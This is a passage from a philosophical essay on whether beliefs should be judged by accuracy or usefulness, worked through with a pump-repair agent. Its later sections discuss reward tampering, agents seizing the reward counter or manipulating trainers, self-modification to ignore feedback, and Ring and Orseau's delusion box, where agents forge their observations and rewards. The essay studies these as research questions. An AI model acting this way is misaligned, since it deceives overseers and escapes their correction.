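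Levinstein (2017) connects usefulness to accuracy in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. He starts with an agent that already has coherent credences and maximises expected utility, and he assumes that all value is ultimately practical. He then asks how much such an agent should value having one credence rather than another.

Levinstein first considers a single decision, whether Alice should take an umbrella. If she takes it, her utility is −1 if it rains and −2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it, her utility is −4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 0.4.

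Alice loses at least 1 if it rains, whatever she does, so this part of the loss doesn't matter for her decision. After subtracting it, she loses 2 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting wet. Dividing both by their total of 5 gives 0.4 for the false alarm, which equals the threshold, and 0.6 for the miss, which equals 1 minus the threshold. The same is true of any choice between two options where one is better if a proposition is true and the other is better if it is false. In the pump example, a needless repair loses 10, and waiting when the pump fails loses 90 more than repairing it would have. Dividing by 100 gives 0.1 and 0.9, so the threshold is 0.1.

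But agents often form beliefs before they know what they will use them for. An agent might later use its credence that the pump will fail to decide whether to repair it, order a spare, or shut down the factory, and each decision has its own probability threshold. The agent can evaluate the credence by the average loss it would expect from relying on it across these decisions.

In the simplest case, the threshold *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the stakes are always the same. Suppose the agent has credence *x* and acts as if the proposition were true whenever *x* is above *t*.

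If the proposition is true, the agent makes a mistake only when *t* is above *x*. It then fails to act, at a cost of 1 − *t*. Its average loss is:

∫<sub>*x*</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *x*)²/2

If the proposition is false, the agent makes a mistake only when *t* is below *x*. It then acts needlessly, at a cost of *t*. Its average loss is:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> *t* d*t* = *x*²/2

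Each integral is the area of a triangle. In the first, for example, the loss from a miss falls steadily from 1 − *x* at a threshold of *x* to 0 at a threshold of 1, so the triangle's base and height are both 1 − *x*.

These losses are exactly half the Brier score, so we have derived a standard measure of inaccuracy from only the losses that bad decisions cause.

Suppose the agent's credence in failure is 0.3 and it considers adopting a different one. It can use its present credence to calculate the expected loss from the change.

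| Credence adopted | Average loss if the pump fails | Average loss if the pump holds | Expected loss, judged by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.05 | 0.451 | 0.001 | 0.136 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.285 |

The agent expects to lose least by keeping its credence of 0.3. Adopting any other credence *y* adds (*y* − 0.3)²/2 to the expected loss, so doubling the change quadruples the added loss. An agent that would like the pump to hold has no practical reason here to lower its credence, because it would expect to make worse decisions if it did. This argument depends on judging the new credence by the old one.

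### Schervish's theorem

The simple case assumed that every threshold was equally likely. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a method for comparing forecasters that covers the general case. Levinstein uses it to drop the assumption. Let *m*(*t*) stand for how much the decisions with thresholds near *t* matter to the agent. It combines how likely the agent is to face such decisions with how much it expects to be at stake in them. The losses then become:

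- If the proposition is true: ∫<sub>*x*</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − *t*) *m*(*t*) d*t*
- If the proposition is false: ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> *t* *m*(*t*) d*t*

By Schervish's theorem, these formulas always give a proper scoring rule. This is because in any single decision, the agent's own credence leads it to the option it expects to be better, so it can't expect to do better by using a different credence. Since this is true of each decision, it is also true of their weighted average. If the agent gives some weight to thresholds throughout the range from 0 to 1, the rule is *strictly* proper, meaning the agent expects every other credence to do worse than its own.

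Conversely, every proper scoring rule, apart from a few odd cases, comes from some way of weighting the decisions. The logarithmic score, which penalises a credence of *x* in a true proposition by −ln *x*, puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. The spherical score, another common rule, puts more weight on thresholds near 0.5.

Levinstein illustrates the difference with a house fire and rain. If he thought the chance of his house burning down this year was 0.01 rather than 0.0001, he would probably pay much more for insurance, so differences near 0 can matter a great deal. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't affect anything he did. Most decisions about rain depend on whether it is more likely than not, and he doubts that any of his would depend on whether his credence is above or below 0.05.

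An agent's values therefore affect how bad each error is, but the theorem holds for any weighting, so the agent still doesn't expect a different credence to do better than its own. This means someone can accept that beliefs are valuable only for their usefulness without accepting that an agent should believe whatever it would like to be true.

For this result, Levinstein explicitly assumes that neither the agent's actions nor its credence affects whether the proposition is true, and that the agent doesn't value having any particular belief for its own sake. As an example of what his measure leaves out, he gives the pleasure of being confident that your colleagues like you. A belief that is pleasant to hold, or that helps make itself true, could be worth more than its accuracy suggests.

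### When the agent knows its decisions in advance

Suppose the agent will use its credence about the pump only to decide whether to repair it. All the weight is then on a single threshold of 0.1, and, as before, 0.3 is no more useful than any other credence above 0.1. The scoring rule is still proper, since no other credence does better than 0.3, but it is no longer strictly proper.

Usefulness still rules out the most dangerous kind of wishful thinking, a credence too low to prompt a repair. But if credences of 0.3 and 0.99 would both prompt the repair, an agent that found 0.99 easier to remember would have no practical reason to choose 0.3, even though it is more accurate.

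This changes as the agent faces more decisions. Suppose it also has to decide whether to order a spare, which is worthwhile only if its credence in failure is above 0.5. A credence of 0.99 now leads to an order that the agent expects to be a mistake, while 0.3 and 0.4 remain equally useful. A third decision with a threshold of 0.35 would make those two differ in usefulness. In general, the difference between two credences matters only if some decision's threshold lies between them.

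Few agents know every use they will make of a belief. A pump agent might face an unexpected question about insurance, and even a small chance of this makes its own credence strictly best, though the advantage may be tiny. Levinstein's argument therefore gives an agent a strong reason to be accurate about things that might matter in many ways, but a very weak one when its decisions are few and predictable.

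### Does the pragmatic view make belief hostage to our goals?

Accuracy-first epistemologists reject this approach. They agree that we can use decision theory to assess credences, but they want to assess them by what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "purely epistemic value", such as closeness to the truth. In 1998 James Joyce argued on these grounds that credences should obey the rules of probability. His argument resembles de Finetti's scoring argument. If your credences break the rules, some other set is more accurate whatever the world is like. Joyce claimed that this argument involves no practical considerations. If beliefs are valuable only for their usefulness, by contrast, whether a credence is good seems to depend on what we want.

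Levinstein replies that the accuracy-first arguments need proper scoring rules, and that it's hard to see why accuracy alone should require them. Suppose an urn contains one red, one green and one blue ball, and someone draws one at random. The obvious way to measure inaccuracy is to add up how far each credence is from the truth. Credences of 1/3 in each colour are off by 2/3 for the colour drawn and by 1/3 for each of the others, for a total of 4/3. Someone who gives every colour a credence of 0 is off by only 1, whichever ball is drawn. By this measure, it is more accurate to be certain that no colour will be drawn, which is absurd.

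A proper scoring rule avoids this result, but an accuracy-first epistemologist still has to explain why only proper rules measure accuracy, and several have tried. On Levinstein's account, proper rules are the rules an agent gets when it averages its losses over decisions. He shows that the rules used in the purely epistemic project have a practical explanation, though he doesn't claim that the project will fail.

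Schervish's theorem limits how much our goals can affect what we should believe. Goals can change how much harm an error does, but under Levinstein's assumptions they can't make the agent expect a different credence to be better than its own. They can make accuracy worthless, though, if a proposition has no bearing on any decision the agent might face.

### The too-few-reasons objection

Critics of *epistemic instrumentalism* take up this last point. This is the view that we have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so helps us achieve our aims. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in a 2003 example that Müller and Díaz's *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference* quotes at length. Kelly didn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and none of his goals depended on it. But if he stumbled on strong evidence that Russell was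 left-handed, he would still have strong reason to believe it. Instrumentalism seems to imply that he wouldn't, in which case it leaves out some of our reasons for belief.

Some instrumentalists reply that even trivial beliefs might turn out to be useful. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, imagines a question about Delaware's state beverage on a quiz show with a million-dollar prize. Mark Schroeder argues that an error about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead to other errors, and eventually to trouble buying a pair of shoes. Levinstein's measure similarly gives Russell's handedness some weight if any decision might depend on it.

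But this reply provides only a weak reason. Kelly claimed that his reasons would be no different, and so no stronger, if he had gone looking for the evidence because he wanted to know. A one-in-a-billion chance of a quiz question can't explain that.

Other instrumentalists look for a relevant aim elsewhere. Michelle Dyke suggests that the aims belong to a person's social group, which maintains standards for what its members should believe. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen argues that what a person should believe depends on which questions they should want to answer. Someone may have good reason to find out whether a lawn treatment harms the environment, even if they don't care. When a person has no good reason to answer a question, he says, the evidence permits a belief but doesn't require it. He therefore accepts that people sometimes do nothing seriously wrong by failing to believe what their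 evidence supports.

Müller and Díaz tested some of these ideas on members of the public in two studies, with 189 and 301 participants in the United States. In one story, a reliable friend tells Nancy that the state beverage of Delaware is milk, a subject that doesn't interest her. Kelly describes people in such cases as indifferent to whether their beliefs on the subject are true, but 69 participants in the first study and 106 in the second thought the character would still prefer true beliefs to false ones. Most of those who accepted that the character was indifferent and had reliable information agreed with Kelly that she ought to believe it. Their average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, was about 5.5 in the first study and 5.6 in the second.

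Participants who agreed more strongly also tended to say that the character *should* prefer to follow the available information, whatever her actual preferences. When Müller and Díaz controlled for the other explanations, only this one predicted participants' answers in both studies. Müller and Díaz see this as support for replies like Steglich-Petersen's. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because someone who thinks for any reason that the character ought to follow her evidence will probably also think that she should want to.

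Willoughby's own reply seems more promising. He doubts that following the evidence is useful in every case and thinks instrumentalists were wrong to try to prove that it is. He compares following the evidence to being healthy. A person may not care about health for its own sake, but it helps with a career, a relationship, or learning to dance, so they usually still have reason to stay healthy when their plans change. Following the evidence is similarly useful for almost everything, and usually has no drawbacks. It also takes practice, and someone who often ignores the evidence when nothing is at stake may find it hard to follow when it matters.

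This reply defends a general way of forming beliefs rather than each belief separately. An agent could have excellent practical reasons to build a procedure that follows the evidence on every subject, even though some of the resulting beliefs will never be useful. This won't satisfy someone who insists that Kelly's reason to believe that Russell was left-handed has nothing to do with usefulness, but an agent can decide how to form its beliefs without settling that dispute.

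### Can a learning agent use the justification?

Demski's objection is more practical. He accepts that the complete class theorem gives an agent a reason to have beliefs, but argues that an agent can't apply the theorem while it is still learning.

The theorem starts with a table of how good each strategy is in each state. An agent that learns as it acts sees only the results of its own actions, so it needs a model to fill in the rest of the table. Levinstein's argument also requires the agent to have a credence from which to judge the alternatives, and estimates of which decisions it will face and how much will be at stake. So a learner would need a good model before it could work out that having one is useful.

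A defender of the pragmatic view could reply that an agent doesn't have to work out the justification itself. Someone who designs a pump agent can see that accurate credences will help it and can build in a procedure that uses observed failures to correct them. The procedure is justified by its usefulness, even though the agent couldn't have proved this when it started.

The theorem also applies to agents that learn without a model. After a thousand pumps, the agent that learned to repair by trial and error behaves as if its credence in failure were above 0.1, but its behaviour is consistent with a credence of either 0.3 or 0.9. If it then has to decide whether to order a spare, with a threshold of 0.5, it will have to learn from scratch. An agent that had kept track of how often pumps fail could decide immediately.

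This is a good practical reason to have explicit credences, but it doesn't show how a learner could use practical success to correct them. Demski's agent still has to correct them by comparing its predictions with what happens. The pragmatic and insulation views are compatible on this point, since a designer could build a protected epistemic layer for its usefulness and still have the beliefs inside it corrected only for accuracy.

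## The case for treating beliefs as decisions

A designer can give an agent an epistemic layer because it is useful and still let the evidence alone set every credence in it. Some philosophers go further and hold that the consequences of having a particular belief count for or against having it, just as the consequences of carrying an umbrella count for or against carrying one. Researchers in agent foundations have reached related views about probabilities in general and about how an agent should update them. Whether such a view leads to wireheading depends mostly on which beliefs the agent uses to work out the consequences.

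### Pascal's wager and its critics

Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God is the most famous case of believing for the sake of a reward. As Ziska (2015) explains in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, Pascal starts from the premise that we can't tell whether God exists. If God exists, believers gain an eternity of bliss, and if not, they lose at most some earthly pleasures. Even if someone's credence that God exists is only 0.001, an infinite reward multiplied by 0.001 is still infinite, so believing has higher expected utility than not believing. But tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also has infinite expected utility, so the argument doesn't show that believing is better than tossing the coin.

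Pascal judges belief in God by the credence a person has before adopting it. He doesn't argue that believers will feel sure of their reward, so he avoids the mistake of the pump agent that erases the wear reports and then expects no loss.

William James allowed people to believe without adequate evidence only if the evidence doesn't settle the question, they could seriously accept either answer, and both their answer and a failure to choose would have significant consequences. Friedrich Nietzsche set no such conditions. He didn't think a judgement's falsity was an objection to it, and cared more about whether it helped people to live.

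*Evidentialists* hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief. W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that nobody should ever believe anything "upon insufficient evidence". He thought such beliefs are likely to be false, and that people who act on false beliefs cause harm. He also thought that a belief held without enough evidence encourages similar beliefs even if nobody acts on it, and makes people more credulous even if it is true.

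Clifford's maxim rules out believing something for practical reasons, but he defends it by appealing to harm, so cases where following the evidence does more harm than good count against his argument. Few evidentialists now argue this way, according to Ziska. Most present evidentialism as an account of what it is rational to believe.

### Choosing beliefs like anything else

Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, imagines a birthday present containing a book about happiness and a machine with three buttons. According to the book, people are happier if they spend time in nature, listen to music, or believe in an afterlife. The first button takes you to a rainforest, the second plays a favourite CD, and the third makes you believe in an afterlife despite your strong evidence against one. Most people would say that being in the rainforest or listening to the CD could be rational, but that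 believing in the afterlife could not.

Rinard disagrees. She applies the same standard of rationality to holding a belief as to listening to a CD, a principle she calls Equal Treatment. If it is rational to listen to a CD whenever doing so has the highest expected value, then it is rational to believe in an afterlife whenever believing in one has the highest expected value.

Evidence still matters on this view, because true beliefs usually help people get what they want. Someone who wants to attend a talk needs to know when and where it is. But Rinard compares a person who always follows the evidence to a singer who always sings on key, even when a tyrant threatens to torture anyone who sings on key. In *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015) she defends a stronger claim, that a fact is never a reason to believe a claim purely because it is evidence for that claim. She also doubts that any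 argument could convince someone already inclined towards evidentialism.

One of her more persuasive cases is a patient with a dangerous illness who is more likely to survive if she believes she will. Suppose the patient's chance of survival is 0.4, but would rise to 0.5 if she were certain of recovering. That certainty would still greatly overstate her chances.

We can give the pump agent a similar choice. Suppose the pump's owner pays a bonus of 25 to any agent that is certain, when it makes its decision, that the pump will hold without a repair. An agent with this belief will wait. Given its present credence of 0.3, the agent expects −5 (−30 + 25) from adopting the belief and −10 from keeping its credence and repairing the pump. If adopting a belief is an act like any other, the agent should adopt it. If the bonus were less than 20, the agent should keep its credence.

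Accepting the bonus isn't wireheading, because the agent gains by its own values and knows, when it accepts, that the pump may well fail. But judging by present beliefs protects it for only one step. Once its credence is 0, it judges by that credence. If the owner then stops paying, the agent will expect to lose nothing by waiting, but to lose 10 if it returns to its old credence and repairs the pump, so it will stay certain that the pump won't fail.

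An agent that tried to apply Equal Treatment would also face the circularity that led Demski to two layers, because it needs credences to work out how useful a belief would be. But Rinard's principle is about which beliefs are rational, and someone could accept it without thinking that a learning agent could use it before having any credences.

### Is the reward a reason to believe?

An evidentialist can agree that the bonus is worth having. The usual objection is that it gives the agent a reason to *make itself* believe the pump will hold, or to want to believe it, but no reason to believe it. A person who heard about the bonus would see why it might be worth taking a pill that produced the belief, but would be no closer to thinking the pump will hold.

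Thomas Kelly's version of this argument is that no one can hold a belief on the basis of practical considerations. Gava notes in the teaching slides *Theoretical philosophy* that Kelly could be criticized for drawing a conclusion about how people should form beliefs from how they do form them.

Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, tries to close this gap. He starts from what he calls *transparency*: when we ask ourselves whether to believe something, the question immediately becomes whether it is true. Someone deciding whether to believe that the pump will hold ends up asking whether it will hold. Shah adds a condition on reasons, which Yamada sets out in a discussion of the argument. Something is a reason for a person to believe a proposition only if it could lead them towards the belief by serving as a premise in their deliberation. Since deliberation about belief is only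 about whether the proposition is true, a bonus for believing it can't serve as such a premise, so it isn't a reason to believe.

Pragmatists have questioned both steps. *A new argument for pragmatism?* argues that Shah's condition on reasons also causes problems for evidentialism, and that pragmatists can deal with them better. Reisner (2016), in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, doubts that we reason only about truth when deciding what to believe. Someone on their deathbed may find the thought of ceasing to exist so terrible that they conclude they will be reincarnated. An evidentialist can call this bad reasoning, but must then argue that only reasoning about truth is good.

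Reisner's main reply concerns a demon who will cause a disaster unless you believe something false. In the simple version, the evidentialist says you have a reason to make yourself believe it. Reisner therefore adds that the demon will cause the disaster anyway if you do anything to acquire the belief. You happen to have the belief already, though you don't want it. Your belief prevents the disaster, but no reason that the evidentialist recognises counts in your favour. The belief goes against the evidence, you did nothing to cause it, and you lack the desire that the demon's threat gave you reason to have. Reisner thinks that only someone already committed to evidentialism would accept this verdict.

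The case is ingenious, but an evidentialist can say that you were lucky. Rain that ends a drought is also good, although the rain had no reason to fall. The example makes it hard to deny that a belief can be good to have, but Reisner needs to show that this goodness is a reason to hold the belief.

His argument for giving rewards a smaller role is better. Suppose a scanner detects which number you expect to see on a screen. If you expect a positive number *n*, the screen will show *n*/2 + 1, and if you expect zero or a negative number, it will show *n*/2 − 1. For example, if you expect 28, it will show 15. Only expectations of 2 and −2 come true. If you expect no particular number, the screen will show 16, and since you know this, you can't stay undecided and follow the evidence. Then someone offers you a prize for expecting −2. You would be right whether you expected 2 or −2, and you have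 no evidence beforehand for either over the other, so it is hard to see what would be wrong with expecting −2 for the prize.

Distinguishing a reason to believe from a reason to make itself believe does little to protect the beliefs of an agent that can rewrite its own memory. Pascal's convert might have to go to church for years to change his belief, but the pump agent only has to write a 0. If its instrumental layer can write that 0, the bonus will change its credence whichever kind of reason the bonus is. An evidentialist designing the agent would have to remove this option, as insulation does.

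### Probability as a measure of caring

Values can also enter earlier, before the agent has any evidence. In the forum post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and asks what these weights mean. They might be beliefs about which world is real or which of many real worlds we live in, or they might measure how real each world is. Under each interpretation, Dai finds it hard to justify any particular weights before we have observed anything. A popular proposal gives more weight to worlds that a shorter computer program could generate, but a program's length depends on the programming language, which someone has to choose.

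Dai leans towards a different interpretation, in which all possible worlds are real and an agent's probabilities measure how much it cares about each one. We usually allow people's values to be somewhat arbitrary, so arbitrary weights would be less troubling. He admits that this adds another hard problem to the ones we already have about values.

Caring more about a world is different from wanting it to be the actual one. If the pump agent gives a weight of 0.3 to worlds where the pump fails and 0.7 to worlds where it holds, it will give up a benefit of 3 where the pump holds for any benefit above 7 where it fails (0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7). It would still much rather the pump held.

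Dai's reading is possible partly because an agent's choices depend only on the products of its probabilities and utilities. If we raise the agent's credence that the pump will fail from 0.3 to 0.6, halve its utilities in the state where the pump fails, and multiply its utilities in the other state by 1.75, the products stay the same, and so do the agent's choices.

| | Original: pump fails | Original: pump holds | Altered: pump fails | Altered: pump holds |
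|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Utility of waiting | −100 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Utility of repairing | −10 | −10 | −5 | −17.5 |

With the altered numbers, waiting is worth 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 0 = −30. Repairing is worth 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−17.5) = −10. Both values are the same as before, as they would be for any other option, so nobody could tell from the agent's choices which credence it has. New evidence wouldn't reveal the difference either, because Bayesian updating multiplies both sets of credences by the same factors.

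Savage's theorem seems to yield a single set of probabilities only because it requires an outcome to have the same utility in every state. In the altered version, the repair bill lowers the agent's utility by 5 if the pump would have failed and by 17.5 if it would have held. That is an odd way to value a bill, but it is consistent with the agent's choices.

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory leaves even more freedom, because it gives probabilities to the agent's own actions. Demski illustrates this in *Probability is real and value is complex* by drawing each event as an arrow whose horizontal component is its probability and whose vertical component is its probability multiplied by its expected utility. Both components add when we combine events that can't happen together, so we can combine their arrows by joining them end to end. The slope of an arrow is the event's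 expected utility. Rotating the whole diagram changes the probabilities and utilities but, within limits, keeps the slopes in the same order, so the agent makes the same choices.

The results can look strange. Suppose the pump agent thinks it is equally likely to wait or repair, and we reduce each event's first number by a hundredth of its second. This skews the diagram instead of rotating it, but also preserves the agent's choices. The agent's credence that the pump would fail without a repair is now 0.46 given that it waits and still 0.3 given that it repairs, as though waiting were evidence of a bad pump. Waiting is worth about −23 and repairing about −9, so the agent still repairs. Demski accepts that such effects are peculiar but thinks it is "cheating" for Savage's axioms to exclude them. A comment on *subjective naturalism in decision theory* explains that adding further conditions,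 such as direct judgements about which of two events is more probable, can restore a unique set of probabilities.

We can tell the two credences apart by scoring them. If three pumps in ten fail, a credence of 0.3 has an average Brier penalty of 0.21, while 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.30. An epistemic layer would therefore settle on 0.3. Someone who agrees with Dai could reply that past failures are a guide to future ones only if we give more weight to worlds where the future resembles the past, and that this extra weight reflects how much more we care about those worlds.

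A reader asked Dai why, if probabilities are up to us, we shouldn't adopt a "wishful-thinking" prior that gives all the weight to worlds where everything turns out well. One reply was that people don't actually care about worlds in that way, and that they don't adopt such a prior for the same reason they don't change their utility functions to value everything infinitely. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would presumably not spend all their money on lottery tickets.

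The reply works for an agent that already has a set of weights. If a pump agent stopped caring about worlds where the pump fails, its expected loss, measured by its present weights, would rise from 10 to 30. It has no reason to make the change, so Dai's reading doesn't let an agent use a belief to justify that same belief. But an agent that cared only about the pleasant worlds from the start would never repair a pump, and it would be right by its own values, so the reading gives us no grounds for criticising it.

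David Matolcsi draws a more limited conclusion in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. He thinks we can understand probabilities through bets, but that in some strange cases the probabilities depend on what we value. Suppose researchers toss a fair coin and put someone to sleep. They wake her once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets each waking. Every time she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting a chocolate with probability *p*. Her credence in heads should be the value of *p* at which she has no preference between the two.

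If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, *p* is 1/3. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is no better than eating it once, she has no preference when her chance of at least one chocolate is the same either way:

½*p* + ½(1 − (1 − *p*)²) = ½

This gives *p* ≈ 0.38. Matolcsi still finds probabilities useful for everyday questions such as whether it will rain, and the question about the pump is of this kind.

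### An update rule that depends on utility

An ordinary Bayesian agent can update its beliefs without using its utilities. It discards the possibilities that an observation rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In a comment on *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy argued that when an agent's hypotheses are incomplete, its update rule depends on its utility function and, in a sense, on its policy (its plan for what to do in every situation).

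An incomplete hypothesis describes some features of the world and leaves others open. An agent can't calculate a single expected utility from such a hypothesis, but it can work out how well each plan is guaranteed to do, whatever the missing details are. Kosoy's agents choose the plan with the best guarantee.

Suppose the pump has a cracked seal with probability 1/3. Otherwise it has a worn bearing or is healthy, and the agent has no idea how the remaining 2/3 divides between those two possibilities. An alarm goes off if there is any fault, and the agent then has time to replace one part. A pump that ends up running is worth 90 and a broken one is worth 0. Before the alarm, the agent can compare two plans.

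| Plan if the alarm goes off | Guaranteed expected utility if a healthy pump is worth 90 | Guaranteed expected utility if a healthy pump is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the seal | 30 | 30 |
| Replace the bearing | 60 | 0 |

When a healthy pump is worth 90, replacing the bearing is the better plan. It leaves the pump running in every case except a cracked seal, so it succeeds with probability 2/3 however the unknown part divides. When the alarm goes off, the agent updates in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each possible division. The probability of a cracked seal is then between 1/3 and 1, and that of a worn bearing is between 0 and 2/3. Replacing the seal now guarantees an expected value of at least 30, while replacing the bearing guarantees nothing, so the agent abandons its plan even though it always knew the alarm might go off.

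If the agent had been working for a fee, and a healthy pump would have earned it nothing, replacing the seal would have been the better plan all along. The observation is the same in both cases, but the agent has to respond to it differently to stick to its best plan. Its update must therefore depend on how much was at stake in the situation that didn't happen.

Kosoy's original rule represents the agent's beliefs by giving every possible environment a plausibility between 0 and 1, with at least one at or arbitrarily close to 1. With utilities also between 0 and 1, a policy's value is the lowest figure that any environment gives for:

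expected utility + (1 − plausibility)

An implausible environment gets a bonus, so it rarely sets the minimum. To update, the agent first finds the environment where its best response scores lowest, counting the bonus. It then assigns a new plausibility to each possible continuation after the observation. Up to a constant, this is the old plausibility of an environment that follows that continuation after the observation and behaves like the worst environment everywhere else. The update depends on the agent's utilities because they help determine which environment is worst.

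Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed these ideas into a theory called *infra-Bayesianism*, which they began publishing in 2020. For each remaining possibility, its update rule keeps track of the original probability of what the agent has observed, without rescaling, and the utility the agent would have expected if it had observed something else. Let *b* be the unknown probability of a worn bearing, between 0 and 2/3. After the alarm, the value of replacing the bearing is 90*b* + 90(2/3 − *b*) = 60 for every *b*. The value of replacing the seal is 30 + 90(2/3 − *b*), which could be as low as 30, so the agent keeps to its plan.

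The policy matters because the expected utility of the other situation depends on what the agent would have done in it. If the agent could have sold the pump when the alarm stayed silent, it would need to include the sale price in that expected utility. With a single complete hypothesis, the extra term is the same for every action and cancels out, so ordinary Bayesian agents can ignore it.

This dependence on values is fairly mild. Two agents with the same evidence can end up in different states because a healthy pump was worth more to one of them. But neither can improve its prospects by picking a more comfortable belief, since the rule makes each agent follow the plan it preferred before the observation. If anything, an agent that plans for the worst case risks being too pessimistic. The epistemic layer also doesn't strictly need to know the utilities in this example. It could store all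 the original probabilities, including those for situations that didn't arise, and leave the instrumental layer to work out the best plan from them, but this would require much more memory and computation in a realistic problem.

### Letting trainers correct every belief

Demski argued for two layers in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, but he has also written that "beliefs are a type of decision". He means that a belief can affect the world if the world reacts to it, not that wanting something is a reason to believe it. Suppose the pump agent's credence appears on a screen, and an operator stops production whenever it goes above 0.5. Raising the credence from 0.4 to 0.6 then has the same effect as pressing the stop button. Demski concludes that we should worry about a system's beliefs for some of the same reasons we worry about its actions.

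He proposes that people who train such a system should be able to correct every part of it, which he calls *complete feedback*. His model is logical induction, a method in which small programs called traders bet on whether statements are true and the market prices serve as credences. A trainer with complete feedback could add any trader to the market, including one that cancels another trader's bets. With partial feedback, the trainer can correct only some of the system's beliefs. The rest are hidden assumptions that help predict the ones the trainer can correct.

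Reinforcement learning gives only partial feedback, because the agent observes its rewards and its surroundings but isn't directly corrected about what the rewards mean. Suppose the pump agent earns a point for each day the pump works. It might assume that its task is to keep the pump running, or to make the points counter go up. While the counter works properly, both hypotheses predict the same points. If the trainer catches the agent tampering with the counter and deducts 50 points, the second hypothesis still fits, because the deduction made the counter go down. An agent that accepted this hypothesis could conclude that next time it should take control of the counter before anyone can deduct points.

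Every reward the trainer gives changes the counter, so no reward can be evidence against the hypothesis that the counter is what matters. The same is true of the hypothesis that the agent should manipulate people into rewarding it. With complete feedback, the trainer could reject either hypothesis directly. Demski thinks this ability is necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

The system would accept all the feedback it had already received, but would not have to trust feedback it expected to get later. The trainer should teach it to distrust any approval it would get by manipulating people. This depends on the trainer noticing and correcting such manipulation, because a hypothesis that starts with enough influence might lead the system to manipulate the trainer into reinforcing that hypothesis.

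Under this proposal, the agent may not adopt a belief on the grounds that its prospects look better under that belief, but the trainer's wishes can now influence any of its credences. One reader objected that a trainer who instilled false beliefs this way would be working against the process that keeps the system accurate. If the trainer taught the pump agent that worn pumps never fail, and three in ten kept failing, the ordinary corrections would raise the agent's credence in failure again or work around the trainer's change. This objection is strongest for beliefs that observation can test. It is much weaker against correcting the agent's view of what its points are for, because no number on the counter could settle that.

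Demski also raises a problem with self-modification. An agent that has learned to distrust illegitimate feedback might rewrite itself to ignore any future feedback it considers illegitimate, which would be disastrous if it were wrong about which feedback to trust. But if it treated all feedback as equally good, however it was produced, it would have a reason to manipulate its trainers. He doesn't yet know whether a single design can avoid both problems.

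## Whether aiming at accuracy protects beliefs from corruption

An agent that picks the credence under which its prospects look best ends up certain of whatever suits it. If the agent's only goal is accuracy instead, it gains nothing by believing that a worn pump will hold, since it will score badly if the pump fails. But it can make its predictions match the world either by changing the predictions or by changing what it is predicting, and a low error doesn't show which it did.

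### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out what several kinds of idealised agent would do if they could control their own senses. It places a device called the *delusion box* between the agent and the world. The box runs a program that turns each observation from the world into the one the agent receives. At first, the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it at every step, so each of its actions consists of an act in the world and a program for the box. A pump agent, for example, could have the box show a green light whatever the pump was doing.

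The agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable world consistent with its observations. They differ mainly in their goals.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | To observe high rewards | Sets every observed reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | To observe that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Forges the observations that would show this |
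| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly as often as possible | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Avoids constant use of it |

The first two results are unsurprising. If honest work earns the reinforcement-learning agent an average reward of 0.5 out of 1, it will use the box by the time its credence that the box exists passes 2/3. The goal-seeking agent can do so at a much lower credence, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and forging the evidence takes three, a credence of 1/128 is enough.

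The prediction-seeking agent is the relevant case here because its only goal is to predict correctly. Each wrong prediction rules out possible worlds that held at least half of the agent's remaining credence, so the less likely the agent thought something was, the more mistakes it takes to learn it. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 1/8 that its world contains a delusion box, and a credence of one in a million in the exact world it inhabits. It will need about 3 mistakes to discover the box but about 20 to learn to predict everything else. So it finds the box first and has it produce, say, an endless row of zeros, which it can predict without making another mistake.

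This agent has no false beliefs about its observations, because it expects zeros and gets zeros. But it has stopped learning about anything outside the box, so its perfect predictions would be useless to an instrumental layer that had to decide whether to repair a pump.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, learns most from observations it didn't expect. It can't learn much from a box running the agent's own program, so it has to observe the world outside it. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows how its world works, and only expect a learning version to behave similarly. The agent would also make a poor caretaker, since it might learn more by taking a pump apart than by keeping it running. A source of random noise could occupy it indefinitely, because every new reading would rule out more possible worlds.

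Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can alter or delete the agent's program. The reinforcement-learning agent can forge its rewards and still see everything else, so under some conditions it behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to survive. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because if it made its observations predictable, it would lose information that might warn it of danger. Its only reason to keep watching the world would be to protect its program.

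### Emily and the imps

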